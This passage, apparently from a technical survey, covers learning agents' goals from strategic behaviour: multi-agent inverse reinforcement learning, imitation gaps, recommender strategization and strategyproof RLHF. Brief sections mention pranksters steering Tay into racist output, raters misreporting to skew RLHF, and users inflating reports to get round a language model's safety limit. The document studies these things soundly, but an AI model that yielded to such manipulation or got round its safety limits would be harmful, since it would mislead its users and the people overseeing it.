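Airline 1 could make money alone on at least 60 routes and at most 90. On the 30 routes where only airline 2 flies, airline 1 might have stayed away because there were too few passengers, or because airline 2 got there first. An analyst could get a single number by assuming, for example, that the more profitable airline always enters first, but the precision would come from that assumption and not from the data.

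Tamer's *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (2003) showed how to estimate the payoffs in such games without assuming which equilibrium the players choose. Whatever the selection rule, an outcome must happen at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and no more often than it is one of the equilibria. Any payoffs that satisfy these limits remain possible. With rich enough data the limits can determine the payoffs exactly, but often they leave a range.

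Federico Ciliberto and Tamer applied this approach to American airlines in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (2009). They let each airline affect its rivals differently, and found that large carriers such as American and Delta did not affect competitors in the same way as Southwest and other low-cost airlines. An airline also affected its rivals more when it had a bigger presence at the airports. Differences between routes helped narrow the range. For instance, if airline 1 usually flies busy routes when it has no competition, it would probably also make money on a busy route that airline 2 now has to itself.

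Without that kind of comparison, the range can be least useful when an adviser most needs it. Suppose airline 2 leaves one of its 30 routes and airline 1 asks whether to take it over. All of the uncertainty between the bounds of 60 and 90 is about airline 2's 30 routes, so airline 1 might be able to make money on all of them or on none.

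## Does a learned goal still hold when the other agents change?

An AI can do just as well by copying a person's best responses as long as the other agents behave as they did in the data. Learning the person's goal helps only if the learned goal still leads to good choices after the other agents change. The simulated rush hour was encouraging because a model built on the drivers' utilities still predicted their routes well after the researchers added a highway. But each driver made only one choice, while rival countries face each other every year, and their actions in one year affect their situation in the next.

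### Games that last many steps

The standard model of this is a Markov game. At each step the players are in some state, such as peace or war, and each chooses an action. The state and actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. Every player has a reward function that scores each combination of state and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value to a player is the player's expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers each player's reward function from a record of states and actions.

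Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) explain in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the early methods differed mainly in what they assumed about equilibrium. Natarajan and colleagues (2010) studied agents under one central controller, so they didn't need to assume an equilibrium. Lin and colleagues (2014) studied zero-sum games and assumed that the recorded behaviour was a Nash equilibrium. In 2018 they allowed other kinds of equilibrium. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) assumed that players respond noisily to one another, and looked for one set of rewards that would explain the recorded behaviour. Fu and colleagues (2021) split the game into several one-person problems, each with everyone else's behaviour held fixed.

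Holding the other agents fixed simplifies the problem, but it treats a rival as part of the environment. Imagine a government that pays 1 a year to guard a border. If it left the border open in any year, its rival would attack the next year and the government would lose 10, after which peace would return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the government does best to guard the border every year.

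A different reward function explains this behaviour equally well. It gives −1 for guarding the border, −9 for leaving it open and 0 for being attacked, as if the government didn't mind attacks but hated an open border. Starting from peace, both functions give every plan the same total, because losing 9 now is as bad as losing 10 next year. If the rival turns peaceful, the government should stop paying for guards. An AI with the second reward function would keep paying for them, and would do no better than one that had copied the government's behaviour.

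Freihaut and Ramponi describe this freedom in general. When the others take the actions they took in the record, and nobody's choices are random, a player's reward function R fits if

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) − A(s, a).

Here a lists everyone's actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that those actions lead from state s to state s′. A(s, a) is what the player would lose by switching to another action, so it is zero for the action the player took and never negative. V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the analyst can choose any V. In the border example, with the rival's response built into P, peace has a value of −10 under both reward functions. A year of attack has a value of −19 under the first and −9 under the second.

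In a one-step game, V only adds a constant to all the rewards. In a longer game, it can shift rewards between today's actions and tomorrow's situations. An AI can avoid the border mistake by treating the rival's move as a separate choice, so that an open border can be harmless when the rival is peaceful. But it then needs evidence about a peaceful rival, which the old record doesn't contain.

### Measuring the error, and what noise repairs

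Different equilibria of the same game can have different payoffs, so comparing an AI's payoff with the demonstrators' can be misleading. Freihaut and Ramponi instead use the Nash gap, the most any player could gain by changing only their own policy. It is zero in a Nash equilibrium and positive otherwise.

Suppose an AI recommends that one security seeker arm and the other disarm. The armed country gets 2 but could get 3 by disarming, and the disarmed one gets 0 but could get 1 by arming, so the Nash gap is 1. The gap is zero if the AI tells both to arm or both to disarm. The gap measures whether advice is stable, but an adviser with a gap of zero could still leave two countries in an arms race that neither wants.

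A single equilibrium without noise is also consistent with very different games. Freihaut and Ramponi reduce this problem with entropy regularisation, which gives players a bonus for acting less predictably and so leads to the quantal response formula. Players then take every action sometimes, so the record includes some situations that a perfectly rational pair would never reach. This rules out many of the strangest reward functions. But they also show that one noisy equilibrium reveals only each action's average reward over what the other players do. In the arms game, that still gives only one equation for a country's two gains from arming.

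They also rely on there being enough noise to leave only one equilibrium. Two security seekers have a single quantal response equilibrium when β is 2 or less. At β = 3, with less noise, they have three, in which each country arms about 7%, 50% or 93% of the time. Even with exact knowledge of both goals, an AI couldn't predict which equilibrium to expect.

To find the rewards themselves, up to a constant, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that the game is zero-sum and that each reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the player's own action and one that depends on the opponent's. In the arms game, the second assumption means that the gain from arming is the same whatever the rival does. That is true of the advantage seeker and the lover of arms, but not of the security seeker. The assumption therefore makes goals easier to find by ruling out the reaction to the rival that the adviser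 needs to understand.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with the number of combinations of actions, which doubles with every country added to the arms game. For noisy players, the number of samples also grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is a lower limit on how often players take each action. If that limit falls from 10% to 1%, the guarantee requires 10,000 times as many samples.

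### Copying what people did without knowing what they would have done

An AI can also copy the demonstrators' policies without inferring their rewards, which is called imitation learning. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to recommend actions to a group of people by imitating an expert mediator. They compare two measures of how closely the learned mediator matches the expert. The value gap is how much worse off people are with the learned mediator than with the expert if everyone follows the advice. The regret gap is how much more someone could gain by ignoring the learned mediator's advice than by ignoring the expert's.

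Tang and colleagues prove that a copy can have no value gap but a large regret gap. In their example, two players share the same rewards, and the expert's advice leads them along a path with no reward. If player 1 disobeys, the game reaches a state that never appears in the record. There, the expert would recommend actions that keep player 1 from reaching a second path, which gives a reward of 1 at each step. The copy recommends different actions in that state, so player 1 can reach the second path by disobeying again. In a game of 100 steps, player 1 can gain 98 by ignoring the copy, even though neither player could gain by ignoring the expert.

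The example shows that people may have good reason not to follow a copy's advice, even if the copy matches the expert in every recorded state. It doesn't show that a copy hurts anyone, because both players would share the gain.

The same gap in the record would be a serious problem in the deterrence example, where one argument for copying was that it would preserve the country's threat to retaliate. If the threat has always worked, the record contains no attacks and no retaliation. An AI could match the country's behaviour in every recorded year and still give in the first time the rival tested it. It would have to learn about the threat in some other way, such as from what the representative has said.

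Data from a country beside an always-armed rival likewise don't show how the country would act if the rival disarmed. The simplest copying method counts how often the country took each action in each state, and chooses at random in states that never came up. After the rival disarmed, this copy would arm half the time, giving a security seeker an average payoff of 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by never arming. A copy that assumed the old habit still applied would always arm, and the security seeker would get 2.

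Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't automatically solve this problem. With one agent, it can beat copying because the AI trains in a simulator and learns where its own mistakes lead. Tang and colleagues show that if the AI treats the group as a single agent, this advantage disappears for the regret gap. A simulator can show where a driver who ignores a recommendation ends up, but not what the expert would have recommended there.

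In their analysis, the regret gap of either method can be as large as a constant times εuH/β, where ε is the copying error, u is an upper limit on the loss from one deviation, and H is the number of steps. β is the share of time the expert spends in the least visited state (not the β of the quantal response formula). If that share is 1%, the possible gap is a constant times 100εuH.

Tang and colleagues offer two ways to remove the factor of 1/β, MALICE and BLADES. MALICE gives more weight to errors in states that people would reach by disobeying, but it works only if all those states appear in the record. BLADES simulates each way of disobeying and asks the expert what to recommend in the states that follow.

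Both algorithms go through every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search and works out how much data a learner needs in zero-sum games. Its guarantee for copying depends on the ratio between how often players would visit a state after one of them exploits the copy and how often they visited it in the demonstrations. If those figures are 20% and 1%, the ratio is 20, and if players would reach a state that never appeared in the demonstrations, the ratio is infinite. The paper also proves that for any method that learns only from a fixed record, there is a game in which the Nash gap never shrinks, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

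The gap can shrink if the AI can question the expert. One of Freihaut and colleagues' algorithms uses a separate tool that computes best responses and needs a number of questions proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the target Nash gap. The other works without the tool but needs a number proportional to 1/ε⁸. Halving the target gap therefore takes 16 times as many questions with the first algorithm and 256 times as many with the second. A follow-up, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025), also uses this approach. Bergerault and colleagues object that it requires control over all the agents in turn, which a real rival is unlikely to allow.

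More accurate copying doesn't remove the problem either. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that for general Markov games, no bound on the Nash gap shrinks to zero as the copying error does. There is also little practical evidence about how copied policies perform against opponents who try to exploit them. According to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), most experiments rely on strong assumptions or use cooperative agents.

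### Learning enough about the other side

An AI doesn't need to learn another agent's rewards exactly if its remaining errors don't affect what it should do. Bergerault and colleagues call this strategic identifiability. In their model, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds noisily. The leader knows its own goal and is learning the follower's. The leader's loss is the best payoff it could get minus the payoff from the strategy that looked best under the learned rewards.

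They prove that watching responses to one fixed strategy can leave a loss that no amount of data removes. The proof uses two followers who respond identically to that strategy. Suppose a country wants its rival to disarm, and has always armed at random half the time. One possible rival prefers to match the country's choice, and the other prefers to do the opposite. Each gets a payoff of 3/4 for the outcome it prefers and 1/4 otherwise. Against this strategy, both rivals are indifferent between arming and disarming, so each disarms half the time. The table shows what would happen if the country changed its strategy, with β = 1 in the quantal response formula.

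| Country's strategy | Chance that the matching rival disarms | Chance that the contrary rival disarms |
|---|---|---|
| Always disarm | 62% | 38% |
| Arm half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Always arm | 38% | 62% |

Whatever the country does, it falls at least 12 percentage points short of the best result against one of the rivals. If it guesses the rival's goal wrongly, the chance of disarmament is 38%, compared with 50% if it had kept its old strategy. The gap between a right and a wrong guess widens when the rival responds more reliably. At β = 4, the chance is 88% with the right guess and 12% with the wrong one. Bergerault and colleagues show that a similar pair of followers exists for any fixed strategy.

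Their solution is to vary the leader's strategy on purpose. The AI first warms up by trying a range of strategies. After each response, it finds the reward weights that make all the responses so far most likely. It then picks the strategy whose response should reveal the most about the weights that are still uncertain. In the example above, it would soon try something other than arming half the time, and the two rivals would begin to respond differently.

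The AI's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√K, where d is the number of unknown weights and K is the number of responses the AI sees after the warm-up, so four times as many responses halve the loss. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√K rate in the hardest games. The d/√K guarantee assumes a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with how reliably the follower responds and how large its weights can be. In their main experiment, though, a warm-up of 50 responses made little difference.

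That experiment simulated rangers and poachers in Cameroon's Lobéké National Park, represented as a grid with 23 accessible sites. The rangers chose among 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and the poachers responded by choosing a site. A site's appeal to poachers depended on its value and on how much of it the patrol covered. Full coverage removed two-thirds of the value. The AI had to learn three weights from up to 1,600 poacher choices, and the researchers repeated the test 50 times.

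On the rangers' original task, the active method roughly matched or beat all the others, even though some of them had the advantage of data from players already in equilibrium and one saw twice as many actions. Its lead was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers ten new sets of priorities and no further data. The rangers then needed patrols unlike the earlier ones, and had to predict how the same poachers would respond. The researchers also built a game in which only one of the leader's actions revealed anything about the follower. The active method found that action quickly, and its lead over choosing actions at random grew as the researchers added uninformative ones.

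The test was fairly easy in some ways, because the AI knew which features mattered to the poachers and how noisy their choices were. The simulated poachers also responded to each patrol plan as if it were the last. Real poachers who realised that the rangers were experimenting could avoid the richest site for a season so that the rangers would leave it unguarded later. The loss also measures only the final plan, not the animals that poachers kill while the AI is learning. The risks of experimenting matter even more for an arms adviser, because few governments would disarm for a year to see how a rival responds.

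### Modelling what each agent expects

Equilibrium methods assume that everyone's expectations about the others are right. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent an explicit belief about what the others will do. An agent scores each of its actions by the long-run reward it expects under this belief, and usually picks a high-scoring one. If everyone's beliefs are right, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. If each agent expects the others to reason one step less deeply than it does, the result is what economists call level-k reasoning.

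Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) used level-k reasoning to learn people's rewards from driving data, and estimated how many steps ahead the drivers reasoned as well as what they wanted. The number of steps matters because it affects what a driver expects other cars to do. Suppose a driver on a motorway sees another car about to join and doesn't brake. Braking would lower the driver's reward by 1, and a near miss would lower it by c. If the driver thinks there is a 90% chance that the other car will pull out, driving on makes sense only if c is below about 1.1. If the driver puts the chance at 10%, c could be as high as 10. An AI that assumed the driver believed the first figure would conclude that the driver hardly minded near misses. A self-driving car with that goal would be dangerous among drivers who don't give way.

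Zhang and colleagues point out that Tian's method works poorly with continuous positions and speeds. They add that a method by Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021) can handle continuous movement, but it must be given a model of how actions change the situation, and it uses an approximation around the paths people took. That approximation could be poor if other drivers behaved very differently.

Zhang and colleagues' own method learns from a fixed record, without a simulator. It learns a set of features that describe each situation and, for each agent, a set of weights that show how much that agent values each feature. In practice, it assumes that agents' beliefs match how the others behaved in the record, so it can infer the wrong goal when an agent has misjudged a rival. Suppose a country is a security seeker with β = 1 and thinks its rival arms 90% of the time, when the true figure is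 10%. It arms about 69% of the time, but with the right belief it would arm only about 31% of the time. A learner that assumed the belief was right would therefore reject the true goal, and could instead infer that the country gains 0.8 from arming whatever the rival does. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs together with rewards to future work.

The new method was tested in three simulated games. In one, two agents could collect their own gems, worth 1 each, or end the game by collecting a purple gem together for 6. Half of the demonstrations were cooperative and half were competitive. The method of Yu, Song and Ermon learned only the competitive behaviour and earned 0.52 per agent. The new method earned 2.95, compared with 3.58 for the demonstrators.

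In games with continuous movement, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.83 with the true rewards when agents cooperated to cover landmarks, but only 0.34 for the adversary when one agent tried to block another. Both figures come from further episodes by the same demonstrators, so they don't show whether the learned rewards would still match the true ones with a new partner or opponent.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to five pairs of mice. Both mice in a pair had to go to the same zone to get a reward, and over time one became the leader and the other the follower. The researchers allowed the inferred rewards to depend only on the two mice's positions and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mostly on their own position in the arena, while the followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partner.

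The followers may stay close because they value company, or because they get nothing unless both mice reach the same zone. In the second case, closeness is a means to food, and the method has recorded a reaction as a goal. One way to find out would be to let a follower get the reward alone and see whether it still stayed near its partner.

### When a learned goal beats a copy

Suppose the other agents now behave according to s′, and the AI's estimate of each action's utility against s′ is off by at most ε. The action the AI rates highest then falls short of the true best by at most 2ε, because the AI may overrate its choice by ε and underrate the best action by ε. Acting on the learned goal is therefore certain to do better than copying the person's behavior if the copy falls short of the best action by more than 2ε.

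If a security seeker's rival has just disarmed, a copy of the seeker's earlier behavior keeps arming and loses 1, so the learned goal is certain to do better when ε is below one half. If the other agents haven't changed, a learned goal can at best match a copy of the person's best response.

Whether ε is small enough depends heavily on how much the others' behaviour varied in the data. The country whose choices revealed a security seeker's goal armed 65% of the time when its rival had a 0.8 chance of arming, and 40% of the time when that chance was 0.3. If the rival now never arms, an AI with the learned goal always disarms and gets 3. An AI that copied the country's behaviour in the most similar recorded situation would arm 40% of the time and get 2.6 on average.

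This still works with moderate errors. If each measured log-odds is wrong by up to 0.1, the estimated gain from arming against a disarmed rival lies between −1.22 and −0.78, so the AI still disarms. But if the rival's chance of arming had varied only between 0.8 and 0.7, the same errors could put the estimate anywhere from −2.5 to 0.5, and the AI might arm. To get the same precision from the narrower range, the AI would need almost 50 times as many observations.

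A learned goal is also more reliable when the AI only has to respond to other agents than when it has to influence them. An AI that mistook a security seeker for a matcher would still respond correctly whether the rival armed or disarmed, but it would have no reason to give up anything to persuade the rival to disarm.

Even with nobody else involved, a person may be reacting to their own limits, which an AI might not share. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) gives the example of a tired captain who values port A at 10 and port B at 5. The direct route to A passes shark-infested waters, and straying into them has a value of −100. If the captain has more than about a 4.5% chance of straying, and the route to B is safe, B is the better choice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the captain sails perfectly.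 A perfect sailor with the captain's true rewards would go to A, so the method rules those rewards out and infers ones that make B the best destination. An AI that never strays should go to A, but it would go to B whether it copied the captain or used the rewards it had learned.

An AI can look for some of these failures before it acts by working out the best action under every reward function that fits the record. In the border example, once the rival turns peaceful, the best action is to remove the guards under one function and to keep them under the other. Keeping them loses at most 1 a year if the first function is right, while removing them loses 8 a year if the second is right. Until the AI learns more, it should keep the guards unless it is more than eight-ninths sure of the first function.

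## The case for changing how preferences are elicited

Cleverer inference can't separate a goal from a reaction when the record lacks the evidence to do so, but an AI's designer can often collect better evidence. In the arms example, the adviser could ask the country's representative what the country would want if its rival were disarmed or if there were a treaty.

Asking people about their preferences works only if they answer honestly, and people who know that an AI is learning from them may have reasons not to. The designer may therefore have to change the procedure as well as the questions, so that nobody gains by hiding what they want.

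### Users who train their recommendations

Suppose a viewer sees a cat video that is worth 1 to them. If they watch it, they expect the next ten videos to be about cats too, and worth 0.4 each on average. If they skip it, they expect the next ten to be on mixed topics and worth 0.6 each on average. Watching is worth 1 + 4 = 5 and skipping is worth 6, so they skip a video they would have enjoyed. A recommender that treats the skip as dislike will wrongly infer that they wouldn't have enjoyed it.

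In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adapt to an algorithm in this way. They recruited 750 people to use a music player for two five-minute sessions, and analysed data from 657 of them. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the researchers wanted to know what music the general public likes. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new.

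The player picked songs at random for everyone, so differences between the groups had to come from what people believed about the algorithm. People told about likes and dislikes rated nearly twice as many songs as those told about listening time (11.7 vs. 6.4). Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds. Wanting to please the researchers probably doesn't explain all of this. For example, people told about listening time rated 3 fewer songs than people told nothing new, although neither group's instructions mentioned ratings.

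Much of this behaviour could be honest, since someone who rates more songs may be giving the algorithm more information. The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from a survey after the experiment. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk, and others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed in case the algorithm played too many similar ones. About 47% described strategic behaviour on the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and the researchers report a large spread around it.

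Later studies have asked similar questions in surveys. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) asked people whether they had ever deliberately interacted with an item, or avoided one, to change their own recommendations. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) put questions about strategic behaviour to people and to AI models that imitate them. Surveys like these miss habits that people don't notice, but measuring behaviour can catch them. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who follow accounts and share posts partly to change what other people see and keep the platform from suppressing marginalised groups. Such a share may reflect the user's politics more than what they enjoy watching.

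Cen and colleagues point out that strategic behavior can mislead a company testing a new algorithm. If people click "like" more often, the company may conclude that they prefer the new recommendations, when they are trying to steer the algorithm away from those recommendations.

### People who teach

People may also change their behaviour to help an AI learn. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot that watches someone walk to a destination and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, someone who is just walking takes the grass and the pavement equally often, while someone who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. If it isn't allowed, both take the pavement.

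Suppose the robot first considers the two possibilities equally likely, and then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, it puts the chance at zero. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching will rule out that grass is allowed, while one that wrongly assumes ordinary walking will only be less certain than it could have been.

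Milli and Dragan prove that something similar holds whenever the person and the robot want the same thing. Let U(person, robot) be how well they do together, and call a robot literal if it expects ordinary behaviour. Then

U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, expects teaching).

The first inequality holds because a person teaches only in ways that help a literal robot. The second holds because a literal robot responds as well as possible to ordinary behaviour. So if the robot is going to misjudge the person, it does better to err by taking them literally.

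They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid towards a goal, crossing coloured tiles that were either harmless or lost them points. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them, so they had a reason to teach. A simulated robot then had to work out which colours were dangerous. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, although the difference could have been due to chance. People probably vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person didn't help.

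This is a warning against correcting for strategic behaviour that may not be there. It applies most directly to a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to mislead it. But when several people want different things from the same AI, they may have reasons to exaggerate.

### When correcting for exaggeration fails

Suppose five people share an assistant. Each reports a number from 0 to 1 for how cautious it should be, and the assistant adopts the mean. Four of them want 0.3 and the fifth wants 0.7. If everyone is honest, the mean is 0.38. If the fifth person reports 1 instead, the mean rises to 0.44, which is closer to what they want. The other four could respond by reporting 0.125 each, which would bring the mean down to 0.3, and then none of the five reports would be honest.

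The AI might try to undo the exaggeration. Suppose it has noticed that people who report 1 usually want about 0.7 and people who report 0 usually want about 0.3, so it moves every report 60% of the way towards 0.5. It now treats an honest 0.3 as 0.42. If the four stay honest while the fifth reports 1, the result is 0.476. The four do better to report 0, which the AI treats as 0.3. The result is then 0.38, the same as the honest mean.

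But the AI reached the right result by luck. If the four had wanted 0.1, they would still have reported 0 and the result would still have been 0.38, even though the mean of honest reports would have been 0.22. The correction gave everyone a reason to send the most extreme report available, so the reports no longer show how much caution anyone wants.

An AI that learns from how people respond to its actions can run into the same trouble. Varying those actions on purpose is a good way to learn a rival's goal, but only if the rival doesn't mind revealing it. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which rangers patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher loses 1 if the rangers are there. If they aren't, poacher A gains 3 in area 1 or 1/3 in area 2, while poacher B gains 1 in either area.

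The rangers' best plan against poacher A is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives A an average payoff of 0 in either area. Their best plan against B is to divide their time equally. But if A always behaves as B would, the rangers will divide their time equally, and A can attack area 1 for an average payoff of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. The rangers' average payoff against A falls from ½ to 0.

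They can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time whenever they seem to be facing B. The real B then switches to area 2. To keep imitating B, A has to attack area 2 as well, and loses 1/3 on average, so A does better to behave honestly. Against the real B, the change lowers the rangers' payoff by only about 0.005. Finding the best plan of this kind is usually much harder. Gan and colleagues prove that even a rough approximation is computationally hard in general, although the problem becomes manageable if the rangers may also choose between plans at random and use only plans that make honesty the best policy. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies followers who keep acting as if they had different payoffs altogether.

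Imitation can also help both sides. Suppose a security seeker chooses first and an advantage seeker responds. The advantage seeker would arm against a disarmed rival, so the security seeker arms, and each gets 1. If the advantage seeker always behaves like a security seeker instead, the security seeker can safely disarm, and each gets 3. Gan and colleagues give a similar example using the prisoner's dilemma. An adviser that recognized the imitation and expected the advantage seeker to arm would leave both countries worse off, as long as the advantage seeker would have kept imitating.

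### Rules that reward honesty

In the example with five people, the AI could remove the incentive to exaggerate by using the median instead of the mean. The median is 0.3 whether the fifth person reports 0.7 or 1. Someone who wants more than the median can change it only by reporting less than the median, which would move it further from what they want. The reverse is true for someone who wants less. The median is therefore strategyproof as long as each person likes a result less the further it is from their favourite. However, the fifth person now has no influence, whereas their honest report moved the mean from 0.3 to 0.38.

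The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick an outcome from people's rankings of the options, when people may rank them in any order. It shows that such a rule is strategyproof, meaning no one can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, only if one person always decides or at most two outcomes are possible.

The treaty vote is a useful exception because it has only two outcomes, the treaty and the present stand-off. If the treaty needs both countries' consent, neither can gain by voting against the outcome it prefers. But this no longer holds if a country thinks voting no would get it a better treaty next year.

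Another option is to choose by lottery. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof way to align an AI. The AI picks one person at random and does what that person wants, so nobody gains by naming anything except their favourite. With the five people above, the result would be 0.3 four times in five and 0.7 otherwise. That averages 0.38, the same as the mean of their honest answers, but a group might not want to leave its assistant's behaviour to chance.

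Ordinary RLHF isn't strategyproof, meaning that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that RLHF can create this incentive because it in effect combines raters' preferences by a Borda count. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If those two raters claim to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 points and B wins. An AI that believed them would also overrate C, which all five raters think is the worst answer.

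*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a rater exaggerates about a feature they don't care about. Suppose one rater cares only about how detailed an answer is, and another only about how warm it is.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Total value if both are honest | Total value if the first rater claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
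| B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both raters are honest, the AI chooses A and each gets 1/2. If the first rater claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the AI chooses B, which gives the first rater 3/4 and the second nothing. The paper proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost as bad as possible for the group, even with plenty of data.

But insisting on honesty can also lead to worse results for the group. The paper uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average value. For instance, if one of ten raters always decides, and the other nine get nothing from that rater's favourite answer, the average is a tenth of what the one rater gets. A different answer might have given all ten raters almost as much as that, making the average nearly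 ten times as high.

The paper's own method allows a small incentive to misreport in return for better results. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. The limit on what a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The limit is higher when a rater's comparisons give little information about some of the AI's possible behaviours.

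Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method falls short of the best average value by at most √(d/k) + k√(d/n). With only five raters, the first term stays the same however many comparisons they make, because it comes from using a median instead of a mean. If three of them don't care about warmth and two care about it a lot, the median weight on warmth is zero. The guarantee also assumes the AI can adjust every feature independently, which isn't true in the choice between A and B, where the only way to get more detail is to give up warmth.

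### An AI that plays your best response

A designer can also leave the rules alone and have an AI handle the strategy. In the first-price auction with two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bidder should bid half their value. Suppose each bidder reports their value to an AI, which bids half that amount. Bidders then have no reason to understate their values, because the AI already lowers their bids for them. Someone with a value of 0.6 who reports it honestly bids 0.3, wins 60% of the time, and gains 0.18 on average. If they report 0.3 out of habit, the AI bids 0.15, and they win 30% of the time and gain only 0.135 on average.

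Under the revelation principle, if a procedure leads to some outcome in equilibrium, another procedure can produce the same outcome by asking people what they want and then playing their equilibrium strategies for them. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new procedure. As the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* explains, a researcher looking for the best procedure therefore needs to consider only a small class of direct procedures. A school system could apply the principle by asking parents for their true ranking of schools and having software fill in the form strategically for them.

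Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, lists four things the construction needs. Someone has to compute the equilibrium, which can be extremely hard, and know the distribution of people's goals that it depends on. People also need a trustworthy party to run the procedure and a way to describe their goals in full. Dube argues that AI agents now provide all of these in practice, but they add the new problem that an agent may not be working for its user.

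The most someone can gain by misleading their own AI depends on how much better the best action they could get from it with any report is than the action they get by being honest. Honesty is best only if an honest report already gets them that best action. Suppose a safety rule limits the auction AI's bids to 40% of the reported value. The person with a value of 0.6 would get a bid of at most 0.24 by being honest, but can get the ideal bid of 0.3 by claiming a value of 0.75. Dube imposed a similar limit on language models from five providers, and with every model users could have done better by inflating their reports. Dube compares this with people rewording requests to get around a model's safety rules, but treats the comparison as an interpretation of the theorem.

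Dube's calculation holds other people's AIs fixed. If those AIs adapt, a user may gain by misleading their own AI, even when it is trying its best for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show this with two firms whose AIs repeatedly choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make.

| Cost firm 1 reports | Cost firm 2 reports | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's true profit |
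|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/50 |

If firm 1 claims a lower cost, its AI produces more and firm 2's AI responds by producing less. Firm 2 has the same incentive, so when neither can gain by changing only its own report, both claim a cost of 2/5 and earn 28% less than if both were honest. Owners face the same commitment problem when they hire aggressive managers, but here they create it by misreporting to their software. An AI that took these reports as evidence of the firms' costs would be wrong about both firms.

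The revelation principle also guarantees only the same outcome as before. If an AI asks two security seekers for their goals and then plays the armed equilibrium for them, they can be honest and still end up with a payoff of 1 each. To do better, the AI would have to use their answers to choose the equilibrium in which both disarm.

### Making a false report costly

People have less reason to mislead an AI if they have to live with the choices they show it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to several people who may want different things from the same robot. The robot watches each person act and then tries to maximise the group's total utility, so each person has a reason to act as if they cared more about something than they do. If the robot uses a common type of learning algorithm, the most effective exaggeration is easy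 to compute. The paper also cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day.

Suppose three housemates each show a robot which dinner they like, and the robot cooks the most popular one, breaking ties at random. One housemate values pizza at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. Of the other two, one chooses curry and the other chooses soup. If the first housemate chooses pizza, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to them on average. If they choose curry, the robot cooks curry, which is worth 0.4 to them. So this housemate should pretend to like curry best.

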